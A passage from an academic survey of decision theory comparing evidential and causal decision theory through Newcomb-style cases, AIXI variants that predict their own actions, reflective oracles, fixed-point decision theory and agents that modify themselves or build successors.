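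Paying $3,000 for something that is available for free seems pointless, but an EDT agent that sees the light will do it. With a perfect predictor, it values its options as follows:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | +$3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | +$2,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and the agent pays, the box must contain the check, because the predictor would have turned the light off for a bill. If the light is off and the agent takes the box for free, the box must contain the bill. So paying is better news whether the light is on or off. Before it looks at the light, though, the agent has no evidence about the coin toss and values paying for the box at −$2,000 and taking it for free at +$1,000. It knows that it would pay for the box if it looked, so it pays the $2,000 fee instead and expects to lose $1,000. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes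 the box for free and expects to gain $1,000.

A defender of EDT might say that the agent loses money only because it can't bind itself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves either, so that inability can't explain why EDT agents do worse. He accepts that a shared failure might not count against any particular theory, but CDT agents avoid this one without needing to bind themselves.

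Ahmed (2020), in *Equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere*, denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which EDT agents do worse. He extracts four possible problems from the example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also offers a case in which both agents have equal opportunities and CDT agents end up worse off. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), who reject EDT, also question Wells's comparison in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They argue that the two agents have different beliefs, and so don't face the same problem, because the EDT agent expects to pay for the box if it sees the light and the CDT agent doesn't. This objection is serious for agents that predict themselves, because changing an agent's procedure will often change its beliefs about what it will do.

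In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) also criticizes the explanation that two-boxers are poor only because they lack opportunities. Ahmed draws a comparison with Frankfurt cases, in which a hidden mechanism would have forced a person to do what they chose to do anyway. Advocates of these cases typically claim that the mechanism deprives the person of the opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't use a lack of opportunity to defend two-boxing.

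Frank Arntzenius made an earlier argument against EDT in 2008, using a predictor who forecasts whether an agent will win or lose its bets. He found that EDT agents tend to lose money in the long run. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, critics found it odd that someone could predict the outcome of a bet and that the argument applied only to long-run tendencies. Wells also rejects the argument, although he agrees with its conclusion.

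Isaacs and Levinstein think that paying not to look inside the box is a poor test of whether EDT irrationally manages the news, because the payment stops the agent from later taking both boxes, a choice it currently expects to go with an empty box. They propose a case in which no later decision is at stake. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and green otherwise. When John sees a red light, he can pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. The captors erase his memory between rounds, so he doesn't know which round he is in, but he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

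John sees a red light and believes that there is a 90% chance of torture if he doesn't pay. If he is someone who pays, a red light is weaker evidence of tails, because it might be red only because he paid in the previous round. To avoid disputes about how to reason after memory loss, Isaacs and Levinstein add that the light is dim in one round and bright in the other, in random order. We can illustrate their calculation with 4,000 prisoners like John, half of whom face torture:

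| | Facing torture and see a dim red light | Safe and see a dim red light | Probability of torture given a dim red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Everyone pays when they see red | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

Paying adds 90 dim red lights to each group, which lowers the probability of torture for a prisoner who sees one. EDT therefore recommends paying if avoiding torture matters enough to John compared with a dollar. But the captors torture 2,000 prisoners whether or not he pays. The payment doesn't protect John or improve any later choice, so his case is stronger evidence against EDT than Newcomb's problem is.

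Ahmed would not call this behaving like an ostrich, a charge that Isaacs and Levinstein say he reserves for theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it isn't evidence that things are fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but still think John's payment is foolish. They accept that a ratifiability requirement would probably change EDT's advice here, but they doubt such requirements because they can rule out every available act.

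An agent that pays not to learn its type when the predictor rewards EDT agents wants to stop its later self from taking both boxes, like the agent that pays not to look inside the box. Like John, it also pays for better news about something that its choice doesn't affect and that no one has predicted from its choice. Whatever its type, it would have at least as much money if it listened to the report. EDT agents who listen get $1,001,000, while those who refuse and take one box get $1,000,000 minus whatever they paid. CDT agents who listen get $1,000, and those who refuse get no more than that. Defenders of refusing can point out that agents who refuse and take one box find the million 95% of the time, while only half of those who listen do, if both types listen equally often. But this is only because the agents who refuse and take one box mostly run EDT.

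## Planning by agents that predict their own actions

The value of an action often depends on what the agent will do later. The agent can choose its later actions now, as part of a plan, or predict them from its beliefs about itself. An agent that doesn't know its own decision procedure has a reason to predict them. Researchers have studied such agents mainly by modifying AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

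### An agent outside its world

AIXI takes an action at each step and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses a weighted mixture of possible environments. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write this mixture as

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Here a and e stand for actions and percepts, ν is a possible environment, and w(ν) is its prior probability. The double bar means the actions are inputs, so the mixture gives a probability to each series of percepts given the actions, but not to the actions themselves. AIXI finds the plan with the highest expected reward under this mixture and takes its first action, assuming it will carry out the rest.

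*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because AIXI plans its actions instead of predicting them.

In a constructed example, cleaning a radioactive room is worth 10 if the robot behaves and −50 if it misbehaves, and cleaning a safe room is worth 4. The robot has misbehaved on 6 of its 20 visits to radioactive rooms. AIXI's record includes these harmful actions, but its plan for the next visit doesn't include any, so AIXI values the radioactive room at 10. An agent that predicted its own actions from the same record would value the radioactive room at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 and clean the safe room.

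Wyeth and Hutter's earlier remedy, "hardened AIXI", recalculates at every step which actions it selected earlier. It can then treat any difference between those actions and what its body did as a feature of the environment. The agents described below don't need this recalculation because they assign probabilities to their own actions.

### Evidence from the next action or the whole plan

Evidential agents can also plan ahead. If h is the history so far, a the next action, e the next percept and π the agent's plan, the values that Everitt and colleagues use in their two versions of sequential EDT are

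Action-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(next step)]

Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, π) · [u(e) + V(next step)]

Both agents assume they will follow the plan later. They differ only in whether they treat the plan's later actions as evidence about the next percept.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a parasite that makes people more likely to pet cats. In a constructed version, half of all people have the parasite. Of those who have it, 80% would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of the others. The parasite does 8 units of harm this week, which the agent won't notice, and 2 next week. A doctor can remove it now for a fee of 4. Next week the agent will meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1.

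If the agent hasn't seen the doctor, both versions of EDT recommend leaving the kitten alone. Petting it would raise the probability of the parasite to 0.8 and be worth 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, while leaving it alone would lower the probability to 0.2 and be worth −0.2 × 2 = −0.4. The two versions disagree about the doctor:

| | Stay home | See the doctor, then pet the kitten | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
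| Action-evidential | −0.5 × 8 − 0.4 = −4.4 | −4 + 1 = −3 | See the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −0.2 × 8 − 0.4 = −2 | −4 + 1 = −3 | Stay home |

The policy-evidential agent skips the treatment because it already takes its plan to leave the kitten alone as evidence that it doesn't need it. A CDT agent sees the doctor. Everitt and colleagues prove that sequential CDT has only one version, because a CDT agent doesn't treat its planned actions as evidence about hidden facts.

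Everitt and colleagues require plans to be time-consistent, meaning that each step must still be the best choice when the agent reaches it. This prevents a policy-evidential agent from trying to make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains, because that action usually wouldn't be the best choice once it was raining.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its later actions instead of planning them. It has a mixture of environments, ξ, like AIXI's, and a second mixture, ζ, of policies that it might be following:

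ζ(a | h) = Σ P(π | h) · π(a | h)

At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward under ξ, assuming its later actions will be those ζ predicts. It then updates ζ on that action by Bayes' rule.

In a constructed example, an agent thinks it is equally likely to be the type that gets up early on 90% of mornings or the type that does so on 20%. A class tomorrow morning costs 3 to book and is worth 4 if the agent attends. The agent's probability of getting up early is 0.55, so the expected value of booking is 0.55 × 4 − 3 = −0.8. If it got up early today, its probability of being the first type rises to 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, and its probability of getting up early tomorrow rises to about 0.77. The expected value of booking is then slightly above zero. AIXI would book in either case, because it would plan to get up.

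Practical learning programs inspired the design of Self-AIXI. Some of these programs search through many possible sequences of future actions, which takes a lot of computation, and then train a model to imitate the results so that later searches can be narrower. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-AIXI as the extreme case, in which the agent's model of its own actions replaces the search entirely. The paper adds that Self-AIXI arguably describes how people plan, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

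### How an agent can include itself in its hypotheses

Self-AIXI is guaranteed to learn to predict itself only if its policy is one of the policies in the mixture ζ. This is hard to arrange, because its policy depends on ζ. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. It also arises when several players try to predict each other, since each player's best strategy depends on predictions about the others. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was in the mixture, but gave no example of a mixture for which this was true.

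Reflective oracles provide one. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program might be unable to answer by itself. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), a reflective oracle can be asked whether a program that uses random numbers produces a certain output with more than a given probability. The program may consult the oracle, so the oracle has to give correct answers about programs that depend on its answers.

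Letting an agent predict its own actions seems to invite paradox. Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of printing A is more than 1/2, then prints B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the program would never print A, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the program would always print A. A reflective oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the number in the question. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program prints A half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

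Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set itself. They prove that the set contains a policy for Self-AIXI, provided that the agent can choose at random between equally good actions. No ordinary program can reproduce the oracle exactly. A program can approximate the oracle's answers more and more closely, but it can't compute how close it is. The result therefore shows that an agent's beliefs about itself can be consistent, but not how to build such an agent.

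### One distribution over actions and percepts

Wyeth proposes an agent that doesn't separate itself from its environment. It has a single distribution, ξ, over whole histories of actions and percepts, and after history h it chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[total discounted future reward | h, a]

The agent conditions on its next action, as EDT requires, and predicts all its later actions and its percepts. In the versions of EDT that Everitt and colleagues define, the later actions come from a plan instead.

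Without the oracle, AIXI-like agents might never learn to predict their histories, because their behavior is too complex for any of their own hypotheses to describe. Adding the oracle gives the agent a hypothesis that does describe its behavior, so standard theorems guarantee that it will learn to predict what happens.

Learning from its own actions would help the agent when it plays against copies of itself, although Wyeth hasn't studied this case. It also lets the agent learn that its hardware sometimes changes its actions. If the hardware occasionally replaces the selected action with a random one, the agent takes this into account and selects the best action. If its choice has no effect, all selections are equally good. But if the hardware always swaps two actions, the agent calculates which of the two would be better to perform, selects it, and therefore performs the other. Wyeth accepts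 this result, arguing that a decision theory should specify which action an agent wants to take if it is in control.

Whether an agent uses one distribution or two matters less than it seems. Wyeth shows that if both kinds of agent use the oracle, each assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other assigns it. An agent that starts with separate models of itself and its environment can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and an agent that starts with a single distribution can learn that it is not part of its environment.

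### Sink or swim

Predicting one's own actions has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an example called "sink or swim". An agent on an island wants to reach another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose crossing is worth 10, drowning −100 and staying 0. If p is the agent's probability that it will swim once it has jumped, jumping is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100. The agent therefore jumps only if p is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. At p = 0.9, jumping is worth −1, so the agent stays. If it jumped, it would swim, because swimming would then be worth 10 and sinking −100, but by staying it never finds this out.

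An agent that followed a plan would count on itself to swim, so it would jump. But an agent that always counts on its plans can't allow for hardware that changes its actions. Suppose 15% of agents have a fault that makes them sink, and none of them know whether they have it. Jumping is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, and an agent that distrusts itself is right to stay. Wyeth concludes that agents seem to face inherent trade-offs between trusting themselves and being able to notice that they shouldn't.

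An agent that would otherwise stay on the island can sometimes leave after a safer test. Suppose the island has a shallow pool where swimming is worth 1 and sinking is worth −5. An agent with p = 0.9 values getting in at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so it gets in and swims. If it thinks it would behave the same way in the sea, its confidence may then rise above 10/11.

### The broken theorem about self-trust

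An agent that is almost certain it will keep choosing well seems to have nothing to fear from jumping. Wyeth tried to prove this. His theorem concerns a deterministic environment ψ, and states that for any ε greater than zero there is a δ greater than zero such that if

ξ ≥ (1 − δ) · ψ^π

then the agent's policy π is within ε of the best possible. Here ψ^π is the distribution over histories that results when this agent acts in this environment. The condition means that the agent is nearly certain of a correct description of its world and itself. If the theorem were true, an agent wouldn't have to assume that its future choices will be good. It would only have to believe that it will go on choosing by the same rule.

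Wyeth has since added a notice that the theorem is broken, and the notice is still there. The proof assumes that the agent values each action at least roughly as highly as it would if it expected to act well afterwards. But the agent can undervalue actions it never takes. Wyeth thinks a special kind of "cooperative" oracle may allow a repair, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

In a constructed version of sink or swim, an agent has nearly complete self-trust but lacks the confidence it needs, which is that it would swim if it jumped. It gives a probability of 0.999 to a correct description of itself, which includes the fact that it will stay on the island. It gives the other 0.001 to the possibility that something is wrong with it, in which case it would jump half the time and, having jumped, would sink 95% of the time. Jumping has a probability of zero under the correct description,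 so if the agent conditions on jumping, only the second possibility is left. Jumping is then worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so the agent stays, which matches the correct description.

An agent with a separate self-model can avoid this if the model correctly describes what the agent would do after every history, including those it expects never to reach. If the self-model includes "in the water, it swims", the agent values jumping at 10. The problem is how the agent could learn this while it stays on land.

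Kim and Lee make Self-AIXI explore at random with a small probability τ. They prove that this agent's performance eventually comes within a small distance, which depends on τ, of the best possible, as long as its hypotheses include its actual policy and environment. Their proof doesn't need the disputed assumption that Catt and colleagues made about actions the agent doesn't take. This comes closest to repairing Wyeth's theorem, but both the result and the agent are different.

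Exploration is also dangerous in sink or swim. An agent that explores 2% of the time, with two actions available at each step, will sometimes jump by accident, and will then drown 1% of the time. Once it knows this, a deliberate jump is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. If it explored more than about 18% of the time, the risk of drowning by accident would keep even a well-informed agent on the island. Kim and Lee's guarantee is relative to the best policy from the agent's current situation. An agent that drowned while exploring could still satisfy it, because no policy would help it any more.

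Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, uses its own history to predict how much total reward will follow each action, without modeling its environment or its later actions. They prove a similar guarantee for it, but show that AIQI can fail if it learns from the history of an agent with a different policy. It then prefers the action that would be best if it kept following that other policy afterwards. For example, an AIQI agent that could swim would still stay out of the water if it had learned from the history of someone who always sank.

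### Cooperation between similar agents

An agent that predicts its own actions can use the same predictions for other agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of cooperation on this. Its agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. If two agents share a design or have learned similar solutions to a problem, what one does is evidence about what the other will do.

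For example, suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let r be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. An evidential agent values cooperating at 3r and defecting at r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r, so it cooperates if r is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. Against an exact copy, r is 1, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

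The agent can cooperate without being certain that the other player is a copy. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other player is a copy and a 50% chance that it tosses a fair coin. Then the probability that both make the same choice is r = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Cooperating is worth 2.25 and defecting 2, so the agent cooperates. A CDT agent would defect in either case, because its choice has no effect on the other player's. Earlier proposals for cooperation of this kind often required agents to read each other's source code.

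Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible given the others' strategies. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given how similar the agents really are, while in a subjective embedded equilibrium, it is best given how similar the agent believes they are.

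They report a proof that their agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' hypotheses include the true universe. They also use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe. Wyeth and colleagues study players that also use reflective oracles but treat the other players' strategies as independent of their own. In repeated games, these players approach a Nash equilibrium instead.

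The proof doesn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose two identical agents each believe they will cooperate with probability 0.001, almost entirely because a fault might affect only their own hardware. If either cooperated, it would therefore expect the other to defect, so each values cooperating at about 0 and defecting at about 1. Both defect, which is the best choice given their beliefs, and a subjective equilibrium requires nothing more. If they understood how similar they were, they would expect 3 from cooperating.

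Meulemans and colleagues also argue that agents should expect to meet others like themselves. A prior that favors simple universes favors similar agents, because describing the same program twice takes little more space than describing it once. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take slightly more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. But there are far more unrelated programs than copies, so the information may be too little to raise r above 5/7.

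Their claim that it is rational to cooperate on this basis does not follow from their theorems about equilibria alone. It also depends on EDT's treatment of acts as evidence, so a defender of CDT could accept all the theorems and still defect.

### Acts the agent is almost sure it won't take

The agent that stays on the island and the twins that defect have the same problem. They have to evaluate an act they are almost certain not to perform, so the value they assign to it depends on the strange circumstances in which they might perform it.

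Demski and Garrabrant discuss a purely logical version in *Embedded Agency*, known as the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code, and it chooses by looking for proofs about how much money it will have if it takes each one. It should obviously take the $10, but it may find a proof of this statement:

"If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

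Suppose the statement is provable and the agent finds the proof. It then takes the $5. The first half of the statement is true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic any "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The agent can therefore find a valid proof that leads it to take the smaller bill.

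Agents that use probabilities can make the same mistake, as in Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example. To use made-up numbers, suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.09% chance that its hardware has a fault that will make it take the $10 and cost it $50 in repairs, and a 0.01% chance that it will take the $10 without a fault. If it conditions on taking the $10, the probability of a fault is 90%, so it values the $10 at $10 − 0.9 × $50 = −$35. It therefore takes the $5, and its low probability of taking the $10 turns out to be accurate.

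Forced exploration can help here. If the agent knows that it picks a bill at random 2% of the time, it has at least a 1% chance of taking the $10 with working hardware. The probability of a fault given that it takes the $10 falls to about 0.08, and the expected value of taking the $10 is about $5.87, so the agent now prefers it. As the agent comes to expect to take the $10, taking it becomes even weaker evidence of a fault. With these numbers, exploring less than about 1.6% of the time wouldn't be enough.

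Everitt and colleagues require the agent's world-model to give every action a nonzero probability, even though the agent's actual policy is deterministic. The model is therefore slightly wrong about the agent by design. Wyeth's agent also gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it can always calculate a value for each action, but that value may not be sensible. He considers it an open problem what happens if the agent reads its own source code and learns to give some of its actions probabilities very close to zero.

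### Acts as self-fulfilling beliefs

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, avoids conditioning on unlikely acts by letting the agent choose what to believe about itself. The theory starts from cases in which holding a belief affects whether it is true, as when confidence helps someone jump across a chasm. Demski, who has described the theory, credits it mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

In FixDT, the agent starts with a function b instead of a fixed set of probabilities. If the agent were to adopt the probabilities p, then b(p) gives the probabilities of what would actually happen. The agent has to satisfy two conditions:

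1. Its probabilities must not refute themselves, so b(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of b.
2. Among the fixed points, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

Demski also requires b to be continuous, so that a small change in belief can't cause a sudden jump in what happens. This guarantees at least one fixed point.

An agent's acts can then be self-fulfilling beliefs. Suppose a robot's arm takes the $10 if the robot's probability of taking it is clearly above 3/4, and takes the $5 if the probability is clearly below 3/4. Being certain of taking the $10 and being certain of taking the $5 are both fixed points. The robot compares them, adopts the first belief and gets $10. It never has to evaluate taking the $10 while expecting not to, because it evaluates each act using the beliefs it would have if it were going to perform that act. Similarly, an agent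 on the island could compare "I will stay" with "I will jump and swim" and choose the second.

This works only if the agent knows which beliefs would come true, and Demski is pessimistic about whether it can learn this. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to two hypotheses. One describes its arm correctly. Under the other, which is false, the true probability of taking the $10 is always half of what the robot believes. If the robot were certain of taking the $10, the first hypothesis would give a probability of 1 and the second 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Certainty of taking the $10 is therefore no longer a fixed point. The only fixed point left is certainty of taking the $5, where both hypotheses give the $10 a probability of 0. The robot then takes the $5, as both hypotheses predicted, so it gets no evidence against the false one.

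Agents can learn some fixed points more easily than others. If the robot came to believe that it would take the $10 with probability 0.9, it would take it every time, and experience would push its belief towards 1. Demski calls a fixed point like this attractive. Near a repulsive fixed point, if the agent's belief is slightly off, the actual result is off by more in the same direction, so experience pushes the belief further away. Demski expects that agents can learn attractive fixed points but not repulsive ones, and the best outcome may be at a repulsive one.

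He considers biasing the agent's beliefs towards good outcomes, and illustrates the difficulty with a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. If the network lowered its forecasts by 10%, there might be fewer runs. But viewers could notice the bias and adjust the numbers back up, and the forecasts would no longer be honest probabilities. The designers could instead bias the arm, so that it took the better bill more often than the robot expected. But the arm would need information about which bill was better, so it would be making part of the decision itself.

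Some of Demski's readers are less worried, because any agent leaves some options untried and never learns what they would have led to. Demski agrees that the situations are similar. But an agent that follows FixDT can't adopt a self-fulfilling belief just to test it, because it may adopt the belief only if it already expects the belief to come true.

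## Whether an uncertain agent should modify itself

An agent that can't predict its own choices can learn more about itself or change itself into something more predictable. It might edit its own code, build a replacement, or commit in advance to certain choices. We call the resulting agent the successor and the original agent the parent. The parent has to choose a successor using its current decision procedure, even if it doesn't know what that procedure is.

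### Why an agent that knows its type may want to change

Suppose a CDT agent knows that it runs CDT and can rewrite itself tonight. If a perfect predictor will scan it tomorrow and then fill the boxes for Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer, because the change will cause the agent to get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. But if the predictor scanned it yesterday, nothing the agent does tonight can affect the opaque box, and becoming a one-boxer would only lose it the $1,000 in the transparent box.

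A CDT agent that can write any successor it likes will therefore include an exception. According to Arbital's online reference entry *Son of CDT*, the successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both boxes if the predictor examined the parent and inferred what successor it would build. Any later successors keep the same cut-off, the moment the original CDT agent wrote the first successor's code. The cut-off depends on whether the rewrite affects the forecast, not on when the forecast is made. If a predictor copied the old code last week and runs the copy next month, the rewrite still doesn't affect its forecast, so the successor takes both boxes.

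A predictor that saw the old code could have foreseen the rewrite, so agents that left out the exception would end up richer. This doesn't persuade a CDT agent, which treats the forecast as fixed whatever it writes tonight. The agent would accept a successor that always takes one box only if it couldn't write the exception. In that case, if p is the probability that the next forecast will depend on the new code, the successor's expected gain over a two-boxer is 999,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p − 1,000 dollars, so the agent should choose it if p is greater than 1 in 1,000.

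Other agents can exploit the exception. Suppose a rival predicted last month that a CDT agent would accept any share of $10 rather than nothing, and so rewrote itself to reject any split that gives it less than $9.99. The CDT agent considers the rival's decision settled, so it builds a successor that accepts one cent.

EDT agents also have reasons to change. Before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, a CDT or EDT agent would spend up to $4,950 to bind itself to pay, if the predictor has not yet made its forecast. Before any letter arrived, an EDT agent would also bind itself to refuse XOR blackmail. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adds that neither kind of agent can credibly threaten costly retaliation, since both would decide against retaliating once the threat had failed.

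A commenter on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* objects that an agent that refuses to pay isn't necessarily inconsistent, because it can foresee its refusal and make a plan that it will follow. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, replies that even this agent would turn itself into one that pays if it could. He says it lacks "self-endorsement", which an agent has if it would keep its decision theory when free to switch to any other.

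### What uncertainty adds

An agent that doesn't know its own decision procedure can gain from modifying itself even if the new procedure is no better than the old one. For example, an agent might have to prepare tonight for a negotiation tomorrow. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its procedure will make it hold firm and a 40% chance that it will compromise. Either approach is worth 10 if the agent has prepared for it and 4 if it has prepared for the other. Preparing to hold firm is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If the agent first rewrites itself so that it is certain to hold firm, it can expect 10, so the rewrite is worth up to 2.4.

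Learning its type would also be worth 2.4, and the agent wouldn't have to change. But learning may be harder than rewriting, since an agent whose code is too complicated to analyze might still be able to replace it with simple code. Similarly, the agent on the island, which stays ashore because it isn't sure it will swim, could install a rule that makes it swim.

These gains depend on the rewrite working, and an agent that doesn't understand its own code has some reason to doubt that it can edit that code safely. If a failed rewrite would leave the negotiator with nothing, rewriting is better than preparing for the more likely approach only if the chance of failure is below 24%.

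An agent's decision to rewrite itself can also be evidence of its type. In the source-code version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor rewards agents that run EDT. Suppose it read the agent's code this morning and will ignore any later changes. This afternoon, the agent must choose between building a successor that takes one box and one that takes both. In the solution where EDT agents aim to one-box, an EDT agent values the first successor at $950,000 and the second at $51,000, the same as taking one box or both itself. A CDT agent builds the successor that takes both.

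Becoming an EDT agent this afternoon wouldn't help a CDT agent, because the predictor rewards the procedure it found this morning. An EDT parent that builds a one-boxer gives up $1,000 for evidence that the predictor rewards the code the parent is about to discard. If the successor knows that its parent chose to build a one-boxer, it should assign a probability of 0.95 to the million being in the box, even though its own procedure is no evidence about what the box contains.

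### Would the smoking robots build causal successors?

The smoking robots seem to have a good reason to modify themselves, since smoke-lovers would do better under CDT. One commenter under *Smoking Lesion Steelman* agreed that the robots couldn't solve their problem by building CDT successors if they had to write a complete program, including a utility function. But they might be able to build a successor that consults the robot's actual utility function whenever it has to choose, and a robot could do this without knowing its own preferences. The commenter thought there was an equilibrium in which both types of robot would build such a successor, so that building one would not be evidence of a robot's type.

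We can test this with the earlier payoffs and equal numbers of each type. If every robot builds this kind of successor, a smoke-lover that builds one gives itself a 0.5 probability of being a smoke-lover. If it is a smoke-lover, its successor smokes and the hunter destroys it, which is worth −90. If it is not, its successor abstains and survives, which is worth 0. Building is therefore worth −45 on average, compared with −50 for remaining an EDT agent that abstains, so the smoke-lover builds.

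The other robots don't build successors. They value smoking at −1, so building is worth 0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5 to them, slightly worse than −50. As someone pointed out in reply, these robots think their successors might smoke, because they don't know their own utility functions. In fact, the successor of a robot that dislikes smoking never smokes, but the robot's world-model lacks the information to show this.

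If the other robots don't build, building becomes a sign of being a smoke-lover. If all smoke-lovers built successors, each would value building at about −90 and not building at about 0, so none would want to build. In equilibrium, smoke-lovers build 1.25 times as often as they would from exploration alone, so they make up 5/9 of the robots that build. Building is then worth −90 × 5/9 = −50, the same as not building. Almost all the robots therefore keep running EDT.

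A robot that dislikes smoking would rather write that dislike into its successor than let the successor consult its actual utilities. But if only these robots did so, writing in the dislike would prove that a robot was safe from the hunter. A smoke-lover would then expect 0 from doing the same and −90 from writing in a love of smoking, so it would copy them and make the choice uninformative again. The robots could also write a rule for switching between the actual utilities and the written ones, but a useful rule would probably reveal too much about their preferences.

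The first commenter accepted these points. The factory could avoid the problem by installing CDT in every robot. A robot's design would then give no evidence of its preferences, and smoke-lovers would smoke.

### What an EDT agent wants from its successor

An EDT agent cooperates with agents that are similar enough to it, but Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that it would choose a different kind of successor. He argues that this successor, which he calls "son-of-EDT", would help agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's rather than agents whose choices are correlated with its own.

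In his example, Alice and Bob each deploy a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy a defector, which never pays, or an updateless EDT agent, which does whatever has the highest expected value according to Alice's prior beliefs. Bob has the same options. If both deploy updateless agents, the agents will almost certainly make the same choice. Alice believes there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless agent, and that her choice of successor is no evidence about his.

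If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it calculates that paying is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = +$4. Refusing is worth about $0, because an updateless agent on Bob's side would then refuse as well. It therefore pays. But Alice makes a different comparison:

| Alice deploys | Her side pays | Her side receives on average | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An updateless EDT agent | $1 | $5 | +$4 |
| A defector | $0 | $5 | +$5 |

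Bob's successor has a 50% chance of being the kind that pays, whatever Alice deploys. Paying would be good news to her updateless agent, but deploying that agent isn't good news to Alice, so she deploys the defector. Bob reasons the same way if he has the same beliefs. Both then get nothing, although each would get $9 if both deployed updateless agents.

The result would change if Alice's choice were evidence of Bob's. If deploying the updateless agent raised the probability that Bob did the same by d, Alice would expect to gain 10d − 1 dollars, so she would deploy it if d exceeded 0.1. Her successor's cooperation would then depend on a correlation that already existed between Alice and Bob.

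Finnveden makes a "no prediction" assumption to separate this kind of cooperation from cooperation based on forecasts. Alice's choice may be evidence of Bob's choice, but it must not change the probability of anything Bob could observe, apart from the effects of his own choice. This rules out Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor acts on evidence about the agent. It also rules out letting the two sides inspect each other's successors, which would make an updateless successor much better for Alice than a defecting one. His conclusion about son-of-EDT is a conjecture based on this example, and he isn't sure exactly what algorithm such a successor would follow.

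### Why the successor investigates its parent

The parent may not know whose choices are correlated with its own, so it has a reason to want its successor to find out. Finnveden uses three agents in a circle to work out which correlations the successor should investigate. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, but not the other way around. This could happen if each agent has already seen evidence of what one neighbor will do. Each agent's choice of an act raises by 0.5 the probability that the next agent chooses the corresponding act. He calls this "acausal influence", although the agents don't affect each other.

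Each agent can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If Alice sends money to Carol, this is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice, so her expected gain is −1 + 0.5 × 3 = $0.50. She therefore sends money to Carol, whose choice is evidence about Alice's, rather than to Bob.

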